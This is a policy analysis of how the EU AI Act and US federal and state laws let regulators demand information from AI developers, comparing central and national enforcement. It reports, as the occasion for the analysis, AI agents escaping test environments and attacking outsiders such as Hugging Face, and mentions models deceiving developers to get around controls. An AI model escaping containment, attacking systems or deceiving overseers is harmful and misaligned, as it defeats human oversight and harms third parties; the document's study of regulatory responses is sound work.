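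Opening proceedings would be the first step towards a fine. If officials still feared another escape, they might first use a structured dialogue to obtain binding commitments on containment. In an open letter, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, call for firmer action, from evaluations to market removal and fines. According to Uuk, they also argue that the Union must gain the ability to verify what companies declare about themselves, such as their computing use and test results.

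### Do the rules cover models that a company has not released?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outsiders while the companies were testing them. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act's research exemption prevents the AI Office from regulating such testing. Commission officials maintain that the Act gives them the powers they need. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

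#### The case against

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market from the Act's scope. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exception. Recital 97, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), says the duties of model providers should apply "once" a model is on the market.

The definition of a provider supports the same conclusion. Article 91 allows information requests only to providers. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, so a model that never leaves the laboratory has no provider. On this reading, a model's escape from a test environment might be a matter for criminal law or a damages claim by the victim, but not for the AI Office.

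Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act, but an agent's accidental escape onto the internet fits the definition of such testing poorly. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Although an agent that reaches the internet is operating in the real world, the companies had planned a test inside a closed environment.

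#### The case for

The Commission's best argument is the wording of Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. Providers can also be required to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk before training ends, which implies supervision before release. If the Act did not apply before release, these provisions would lose much of their effect.

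Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of training, and providers should manage systemic risk from then on. The Code of Practice likewise requires companies to assess risks before release. It also requires them to report cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying itself out of secure storage, which could easily happen during development.

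Neither the Commission's interpretation nor the Code can extend the Act. A court may reject the interpretation, and the Code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so the AI Office can ask whether they follow it, but it could fine them only for breaching the Act.

The two sides can be partly reconciled if the duties attach when a company releases a model but cover how the company developed it. After release, the AI Office could examine the model's whole history, including an escape during testing. This reading would give the word "development" in Article 55 a purpose without cancelling the exemption, but it would not help the AI Office with a model that the company never releases.

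#### Models that a company uses only for its own work

Besides testing unreleased models, a developer may keep its strongest one in-house for months or indefinitely, for its own engineers to write code or run experiments. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out two ways the Act might cover this internal use.

The first relies on another part of Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act allows a company to put a system into service for its own use, so an internal coding assistant could bring its underlying model under the Act. The recital excludes purely internal processes, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its public chatbot might struggle to show that the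 model is not essential.

The second would interpret "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. This is harder to defend because the Act defines the phrase in terms of "supply" on the Union market, and a company does not ordinarily supply something to itself.

Location is a problem for both arguments. Own use counts only if it takes place in the Union, so the first argument would not cover an assistant used solely by engineers in San Francisco. The Commission has a much better case if staff in Dublin or Paris use it too.

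#### What the AI Office can ask and punish

The AI Office can probably request some information about unreleased models, even where providers' duties don't cover those models. OpenAI and Anthropic provide released models, so Article 91 lets the Office ask them for whatever it needs to assess their compliance for those models. If a company runs its released and unreleased models on the same infrastructure, with the same security team and the same procedure for approving dangerous tests, an escape by one model is evidence about how well the company protects the others. The Office would have to state that link in its request. A company could challenge a demand for every record of an internal prototype if the demand had no connection to a released model.

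| The model at the time of the incident | Do the duties apply? | Can the AI Office ask about it? |
|---|---|---|
| On the Union market, and under further testing | Yes; the exemption covers only testing before release | Yes |
| Unreleased, but released later | Disputed; the Commission's view is that they apply during development | Yes, at least after release |
| Used only for the company's own work | Disputed; the case is stronger if staff in the Union use it | Probably, if the answer bears on a released model |
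| A research prototype, never used for anything else | Probably not | Only as evidence about released models |

The recent incidents may fall into several of these rows. The online post about Anthropic's review names Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model. According to Soares, two OpenAI models were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The legal position depends on which of these models were on the Union market on the day of each incident, and the Commission has declined to say which model versions are available in the Union.

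The Commission would also have to show that a risk arose at Union level, which may be why it asked where the Union was affected. This would be easier to show if the attack were on a European company, though an attack on an American one could still qualify, less directly, if it revealed a weakness in a model that Europeans use.

Timing is another difficulty, because the power to fine began only after the attack on Hugging Face and the three incidents that Anthropic found. A company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that ended before then. The Commission would be safer relying on later conduct, such as a containment failure that the company left uncorrected, a late incident report, or a misleading answer to one of the requests.

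## Is central enforcement more effective than national enforcement?

In early 2026, the EU's Member States argued over how far the Digital Omnibus should go in moving supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects written comments from 21 Member States on a February draft. Several called their views preliminary, but the comments set out most of the arguments on both sides.

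### Arguments for a central regulator

Few people in Europe know how to test a frontier model. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, who calls the pool of AI talent with European nationality "very small". If 27 authorities recruited from that pool, they would compete for the same people, and some countries would probably hire nobody. Poland had serious doubts about the Omnibus but recognised the technical and organisational advantages of central supervision. Germany accepted that central supervision could reduce national authorities' work.

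A single regulator also gives companies a single interpretation of the law. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art testing but does not specify how much is enough, so 27 national authorities could each interpret it differently. But if the AI Office interprets it wrongly, the mistake applies across the Union and only the courts can correct it.

The Commission has more bargaining power than any one country because it can restrict a model across the whole Union. Even so, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before August 2026. The Office could not yet fine developers for refusing access, and a small country's regulator is unlikely to have done better.

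Central supervision also prevents forum shopping, in which a company sets up its European headquarters wherever it expects the mildest regulator.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed in a joint opinion on the Omnibus that supervision of these systems would benefit from centralisation. They gave up little by agreeing, since privacy regulators keep their own powers under data protection law.

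### Arguments for national authorities

The Netherlands warned that the AI Office would sometimes lack expertise in the field where people use a system. Germany made a similar point about finance, where supervisors already know the banks and their software. The AI Office may understand the language model inside a credit-scoring tool better than a financial supervisor does, but it knows less about lending.

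Germany also objected that the same-company rule assigns a supervisor according to who developed the model, regardless of the system's risk. Two recruitment tools with identical functions and faults can therefore have different supervisors. The Netherlands expected the AI Office's share of supervision to grow as general-purpose models became cheaper to build, because more small organisations would develop both a model and a system. Poland thought concentration among model developers could have the same effect.

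A market surveillance authority sees the internal processes and data of the bodies it supervises, including police forces and courts. Austria's objection was the most fundamental. It argued that only an independent national authority should have that access, and that the AI Office was not "by any stretch" independent of political functions. Poland worried that supervising AI in public institutions could give the Commission access to sensitive data on millions of people.

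Estonia questioned whether exclusive powers for the AI Office were lawful. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the Union should act only where Member States cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Estonia therefore wanted to limit the AI Office to cases with a cross-border element. That limit would have excluded few large chatbots, but it could have let an Estonian authority keep supervising a tool used only by Estonian schools.

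Exclusive powers also leave a gap in enforcement if the AI Office does not act. The Netherlands pointed out that national authorities could not intervene even if they suspected a breach. The EDPB and EDPS shared this concern and doubted that a general duty to cooperate would be enough.

Ireland urged the EU to wait until it could judge whether the division of powers under the Digital Services Act (DSA) had worked. It proposed that the AI Office supervise AI inside the largest platforms only where the authority in the company's home state had not already acted on the same infringement. Many of those companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland would have had the first opportunity to act in many cases.

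Other contributors cared more about a clear boundary than about where it lay. Italy and the Czech Republic asked for a definition of "undertaking", the term that determines which corporate groups fall under the AI Office. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, asked for "unambiguous clarity" about who supervises what.

A central regulator can learn about users and sectors from an advisory body. As Marcelin explains, the Act provides for an advisory forum of industry, start-ups, civil society and academics. But in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, civil society groups complained that the forum was taking too long to set up. The call for members had closed in September 2025.

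### What the governments obtained

Parliament and the Council, which represents the Member States' governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026), it listed specific exceptions to the AI Office's powers. The final law met some of the governments' objections:

| What they wanted | Who asked | Result |
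|---|---|---|
| Police, border control and courts to stay national | Austria, Netherlands | Adopted |
| Finance to stay national | Germany | Adopted for systems that financial institutions provide |
| Systems that decide on welfare benefits to stay national | Netherlands | Not adopted |
| Prohibited practices to stay national | Austria | Not adopted |
| National authorities able to raise concerns on their own initiative | Slovakia | Adopted; the AI Office must answer a formal referral within four months |
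| AI Office limited to cross-border cases | Estonia | Not adopted |
| The home state to act first on platforms | Ireland | Not adopted |
| Safeguards against the Commission both certifying and supervising a system | Spain | Partly adopted; notified bodies must do the testing |

The referral procedure only partly closes the gap that the Netherlands described, because a national authority still can't step in if the AI Office declines to act.

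### The record of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's privacy law, relies on national authorities to supervise even very large companies. It has applied since May 2018. In a cross-border case, the lead authority is the one in the country of the company's main establishment. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute by a binding vote. The Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for Meta, Google, TikTok and several others.

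Two complaints from the law's first day, 25 May 2018, show how much the procedure matters. The Austrian privacy group noyb accused Google and Facebook of forcing users to consent to the use of their data. Google did not yet have a main establishment in the Union for this purpose, so the French authority could decide the case alone. It fined Google EUR 50 million in January 2019, eight months after the complaint.

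The complaint against Facebook went to the Irish data protection authority, which adopted its final decision on 31 December 2022, 55 months later. The Irish authority had proposed a fine of EUR 28 million to EUR 36 million and largely accepted Facebook's legal argument. Other authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) overruled the Irish position, and the final fine was EUR 210 million.

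Christoph argues that central enforcement of the AI Act avoids the fragmentation that slowed the GDPR, and notes that some privacy authorities have faced criticism for poor resources and inconsistent decisions. The French case complicates this argument because a national authority acted quickly when it did not have to share the decision. The GDPR's worst delays came from a system that sent most of the largest cases to one small country and then gave every other country a say in the decisions.

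The other countries' involvement also improved some outcomes. In December 2020, Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp at most EUR 50 million. After the EDPB intervened in 2021, the final fine was EUR 225 million. Ireland had not planned to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but in 2023 the EDPB told it to do so, and the fine was EUR 1.2 billion. By contrast, if the AI Office is too lenient, the AI Board can only advise it to reconsider.

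The Union changed the procedure in November 2025 by adopting a regulation that gives the lead authority 15 months to finish an ordinary cross-border investigation, with up to 12 more in the most complex cases. The authority has 12 months to finish simple cases. The rules apply from April 2027, so their effect is still unknown. Even the longest permitted investigation would take about half as long as the Facebook case, though a dispute before the EDPB would add to that time.

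### The record of the Digital Services Act

By contrast, only the Commission can enforce the DSA's specific duties for very large online platforms and search engines. Those duties began to apply to the first group of these services in late August 2023.

The Commission started quickly. In October 2023 it sent formal requests for information to X, Meta and TikTok, and it had opened proceedings against all three by the end of April 2024. In January 2024 it asked 17 services how they give researchers access to public data. In March it asked eight services about the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes during elections. In these three rounds alone, it sent 28 requests.

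Most requests did not lead to a case on the same subject. Within four months, four of the 17 services asked about researchers' access (TikTok, AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram) faced proceedings that covered the issue. By the end of May 2025, the Commission had opened proceedings concerning ten services in all.

The first fine took much longer. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company EUR 120 million on 5 December 2025. The fine covered misleading verification badges, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The harder questions about illegal content and disinformation remained unresolved.

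A case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, went much faster. On 17 April 2024, the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the app's risk assessment. TikTok missed the deadline. Five days after the request, the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later. By 5 August, its promise to keep the rewards out of the Union was legally binding.

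| Case | Who decided | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, forced consent (GDPR) | France alone | EUR 50 million | 8 months from the complaint |
| Facebook, forced consent (GDPR) | Ireland, with other authorities | EUR 210 million | 55 months from the complaint |
| X, badges, advertising and data access (DSA) | Commission | EUR 120 million | 26 months from the first request |
| TikTok Lite, rewards (DSA) | Commission | Binding commitments | Under 4 months from the request |

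Four cases are too few for a reliable comparison, and they concern different laws. But they suggest that a single decision-maker saves time, whether it is in Paris or Brussels. They also suggest that the Commission works fastest when the problem is narrow, the company wants to settle and the Commission can credibly threaten interim measures. In a case over an escaped AI agent, that threat is the most doubtful of the three conditions, because courts may not uphold the AI Office's power to order interim measures against a model provider.

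Central enforcement of the DSA has had mixed effects on the platforms. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) cites a study of posts from 2023 and 2024 that found no overall decline in harmful content after the law took effect. The posts predate the first fine, so the study provides little evidence about whether penalties work. The report also cites a review that found Google and TikTok had stronger measures against disinformation than Meta and Microsoft.

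A central regulator does not necessarily use its powers often. The Commission is the sole enforcer of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Union's competition rules for the largest platforms. In July 2026, European entrepreneurs and investors wrote in *Finish the job. Enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026) that the promise to enforce the DMA was "still largely unkept". By the end of that month, the Commission had announced an EUR 890 million fine on Google under the DMA.

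### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

The case for central enforcement depends on the AI Office having the experts that national authorities lack. In December 2024, the German MEP Axel Voss called it "massively understaffed" in *Getting serious about AI rules*, with around 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act. According to Transformer, it had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to at least 160. But in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145.

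Only about half of these people work in the units that matter most for enforcement: 72 in total, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, so these units had little more than two people for each company. The same staff also have to write guidance, supervise the AI systems that the Omnibus added, and answer national authorities.

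The Commission proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes these people as an expansion already under way, but Soares reports that the posts depend on the Union's 2027 budget. Outside estimates of need are much higher than current staffing:

| | Staff |
|---|---|
| The two main units, July 2026 | 72 |
| The same units if they received all 38 new posts | 110 |
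| Pour Demain's recommendation for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030 | At least 160 |
| Voss's recommendation for the two units | At least 200 |
| The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, August 2025 | About 250 |

Christoph cites an estimate from Pour Demain, one of the civil society groups calling for firmer enforcement. Neither this estimate nor Voss's is a neutral measurement of workload, and they do not cover exactly the same tasks. But even with every new post, the two units would have about 30% fewer people than the lower estimate.

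Britain's AI Security Institute is hard to compare with the Commission because it tests advanced models but has no equivalent law to enforce. According to Transformer, it began with GBP 100 million in funding, more than twice the AI Office's EUR 46.5 million. The institute now reports funding of GBP 66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It can recruit people of nearly any nationality and pay them more than normal civil service rates.

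The AI Office can recruit only EU citizens, and its pay follows fixed scales. Transformer found advertised salaries of roughly USD 55,000 to USD 120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two people left the office for the British institute in 2025.

The AI Office's work is also harder to fund than supervision under the DSA. Large platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to cover their own supervision under the DSA. Model providers pay no such fee, so the AI Office has to compete for money with everything else in the Union budget.

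National authorities may not have more capacity than the AI Office. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that each Member State would need between one and 25 full-time staff, depending on its existing bodies. That comes to between 27 and 675 people across the Union. The upper figure is far more than the AI Office has, but the lower one would leave a single official in each country responsible for everything from exam software to job applications. Many countries were also late in appointing their authorities, so moving some systems to the AI Office may have been the only way to supervise those systems soon.

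In May 2026, five MEPs from different political groups wrote to the Commission, warning that the AI Office's staffing plans did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", according to The Next Web. Virkkunen has told Parliament that most of the AI safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. The office can also draw on the scientific panel's 60 experts. Outside experts can run tests, but officials still have to choose the questions, judge the answers and defend decisions in court.

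Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that signed an open letter calling for early use of the powers, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems the most realistic use of a small staff, but it also strengthens the objections to exclusive powers, because the AI Office would have less time for a flawed recruitment or exam tool that only it can supervise.

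### Political pressure and independence

The Commission both imposes fines and negotiates trade agreements for the Union, so a foreign government that dislikes a fine can threaten the Commission with tariffs. The United States has repeatedly made such threats. In AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* (2025), civil society groups urged Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to stand firm after President Trump threatened tariffs and export controls against countries that regulate American technology companies.

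The same week, Reuters reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up an antitrust fine on Google while the Union waited for the United States to lower tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the EUR 2.95 billion fine a few days later. Trade policy appears to have affected the timing of the decision but not the outcome.

The United States has kept up its pressure. On 23 December 2025, 18 days after the fine on X, it barred entry to four campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA. According to Soares, after the DMA fine on Google in 2026, Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

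Pressure also comes from within the Union. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Given the possible economic and geopolitical harm, commissioners had not yet decided whether to tighten regulation. Voss, a member of von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field.

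The Commission replies that it will keep enforcing its rules. Virkkunen repeated this in autumn 2026 while acknowledging American opposition to international regulation, and argued that rules build the trust that innovation depends on. The Union's treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. The Commission's best evidence is that it fined X and Google despite explicit threats. But those fines don't rule out the possibility that officials have quietly decided not to open other investigations, since such decisions leave no trace.

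National regulators face pressure too. A government may not want its authority to antagonise a large local employer, and a small country has less leverage in a dispute with the US government than the EU does. Legal independence doesn't guarantee vigorous enforcement either. The GDPR requires privacy authorities to be completely independent, but the Irish authority still proposed fines that its counterparts considered far too low.

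A separate European agency would put some distance between AI enforcement and trade policy. Its director would not sit in the same meetings as the trade commissioner, and the AI Office's work would move out of the institution that also promotes European AI. But the agency would still depend on the Union budget, and creating it would take years.

A separate EU agency might also be unable to take the most important decisions. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that the Union's institutions may not delegate wide political discretion to outside bodies. The Court relaxed this rule in 2014, when it allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority to ban certain trades under strict conditions. The power to withdraw an AI model from the market when "necessary and appropriate" is much less tightly defined, so legislators would probably have to narrow it before giving it to an agency.

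EU medicines regulation offers a compromise. The European Medicines Agency assesses a drug and publishes its opinion, but the Commission formally authorises it. An AI agency could likewise investigate a model and recommend a fine or a restriction. The Commission could still refuse for reasons of trade policy, but it would have to do so in public, against a written recommendation.

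## How does the United States divide these powers between federal and state government?

As of December 2026, no American federal agency has a power like the one Article 91 gives the AI Office to question any model provider about its compliance. Federal officials test advanced models mostly because the developers have agreed to it. The binding requirements to disclose safety information come from state laws, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which imposes its duties from 1 January 2027.

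### Federal testing by agreement

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report safety test results to the federal government for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes early agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The AI Office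 can demand this kind of access under Article 92. Meta had still not signed an agreement in late June, when the White House was pressing it to do so (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

*Check Before Launch*, by the think tank Third Way, argues that voluntary review won't last because a developer can withdraw at any time. It also argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing. Britain's AI Security Institute receives more than five times as much each year.

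Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second voluntary arrangement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on their cyber capabilities. A model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore fall outside the arrangement. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

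The administration finalised the framework's details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made further promises in an accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls and hire outside auditors. A committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditors' reports, so the accord doesn't give a regulator the right to read them. In December the companies set a deadline of 31 December for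 hiring the auditors, but no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Some federal agencies can compel companies to provide information for narrower purposes. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The Commission could use the same power to ask about frontier models, but it has no standing programme for collecting developers' safety tests and no AI law that says what those tests must cover.

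### Control over release as a source of leverage

The federal government can stop a model more easily than it can demand documents about it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter two weeks later let certain trusted partners use Mythos again.

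The directive's legal basis is contested. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the authority plausible but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown points out that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer of Anthropic has sued to overturn the directive. The department imposed the controls without consulting other agencies, and the responsible official told a House committee that interagency review was not required, according to S&P Global (2026).

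The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a developer that has watched this happen has good reason to cooperate when officials ask to see a new model. It cites OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model broadly only after the administration approved the release in July.

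The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own announcement supports its account of the launch. "Voluntary" therefore overstates how freely a developer can refuse in practice. The arrangement still differs from a power to demand information, because officials who rely on an implied threat don't have to state a purpose, limit their questions to what is necessary or justify themselves to a court. The public can't tell what they asked, and the developer has no clear legal duty to answer completely.

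### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)).

The Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may also pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

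| What a large developer must disclose | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework: how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects model weights and uses outside evaluators | The public | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days |
| A report on each new frontier model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | The public | By the time of release |
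| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

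SB 53 expressly covers internal use, while it is still disputed whether the AI Act does. However, the state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment.

Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

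The office itself has little power to verify what it receives. SB 53 doesn't give it a general right to demand the test results behind a summary or to test a model. A company may well satisfy the statute with a summary that is accurate but gives little detail.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", but that term applies only above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or above $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so the duty to report that attack in California probably depends on this last category. The European Code of Practice expressly includes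 serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the Act requires, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own safety framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with a turnover of EUR 40 billion, the maximum fine for a misleading answer to the AI Office is more than a thousand times higher, though one course of conduct in California could involve several violations.

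The design cleverly makes the framework binding. A company can choose its own safeguards, but once it publishes them, the attorney general can hold it to them. But this may lead a cautious lawyer to advise the company to promise less.

### What New York adds

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, which passed them in 2026. Descriptions of the Act based on the June 2025 bill are therefore unreliable. The amended Act closely follows California's law, including its requirement that large developers publish their safety frameworks, but differs in three ways that affect enforcement.

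A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, which is used to supervising companies continuously. The office can make rules and must report every year, so it may become more like a specialist AI regulator than California's emergency office. The attorney general must go to court to seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

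A company with customers in both states will probably write one framework to satisfy both laws and report incidents by the shorter deadline. The laws' requirements could still diverge, since New York's office may interpret similar wording differently or add detail through its rules.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Both states can demand information beyond what a company volunteers in its reports. When investigating a possible breach of state law, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can issue a subpoena, which is a compulsory demand for documents or testimony.

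In California, this power comes from sections 11180 to 11191 of the Government Code. The attorney general can demand documents, send a company written questions and summon witnesses to answer under oath. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that such a demand must concern a matter the agency may investigate, be reasonably specific and seek relevant information. The state doesn't need evidence of a breach first. Neither does the AI Office when it makes a request under Article 91, but it can't summon a model provider's engineers.

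Suppose the developer of Model X were based in San Francisco and had claimed in a published summary that its filter withstood attacks. If the attorney general suspected that the summary was misleading, they could subpoena the unredacted report, the test results and the emails in which staff discussed what to publish. SB 53 would help because it requires the company to keep the redacted material for five years.

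In California, if the company refuses to answer, the attorney general must ask a court to order it to comply, and the court can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys. The company can therefore dispute whether the question was proper before it faces any penalty for not answering. The Commission, by contrast, can fine a provider itself, and the provider then has to challenge the fine.

States can also sue model providers. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A state can base such a suit on general laws that protect consumers and the public, so SB 53's narrow definition of an incident need not prevent it.

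The lawsuit gives California access to discovery, the stage at which each side can make the other produce evidence. In a California state court, the process works roughly like this:

1. Ten days after serving the summons, the state can start demanding documents, such as test plans, security logs and records of who approved the tests.
2. The company normally has 30 days to produce them or object, for instance because a demand is irrelevant or too burdensome.
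3. The state can question employees under oath about what the documents mean.
4. If the company holds something back, a judge can order it to produce the material. For serious disobedience, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved or even decide the case against the company.

For the attack on Hugging Face, the state would want to know whether staff had warned that the test environment was insecure. That evidence would help show whether the attack was foreseeable, and a company is unlikely to include it in a public safety report.

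Discovery burdens the state too. OpenAI can demand evidence from it in return, and arguments over a single set of documents can last months. Legal advice from the company's in-house lawyers is privileged in discovery, whereas the AI Office could demand it. A judge can restrict who sees trade secrets. But evidence used at trial normally becomes public, so a lawsuit could reveal more to outsiders than a confidential reply to the Commission.

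### Federal bills before Congress

Congress has considered many AI bills but has not passed a general law on frontier models. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose.

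Three later proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Don Beyer, with two colleagues |
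| What the developer must submit to | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Evaluation and government approval before release | Government tests before internal or external use, against government standards |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators |
| Evaluators inside the company | No government evaluators | No government evaluators | Yes |
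| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Under MONITOR, the government could decline to approve a model if the company withheld its test results, so it would not need to impose a fine. This gives the developer a strong reason to respond quickly, but it works only for models that the developer wants to release. FRONTIER would leave more to the verification organisations. They could pay market salaries for scarce experts, which governments struggle to do, but officials would then learn about a model mainly from these organisations' reports.

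The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Evaluators working inside a company could see failed tests and internal disagreements before anyone wrote them up, and could examine models that are never released to the public. CAISI could also make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, which would require regular information about ongoing research. The risk is that evaluators who spend years alongside a company's staff come to share their outlook. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the draft would not apply for 18 months.

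None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two have none. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Attempts to override state law

Federal law can displace state law, which American lawyers call "preemption". Congress can preempt state AI laws by statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. This limit has shaped the administration's strategy.

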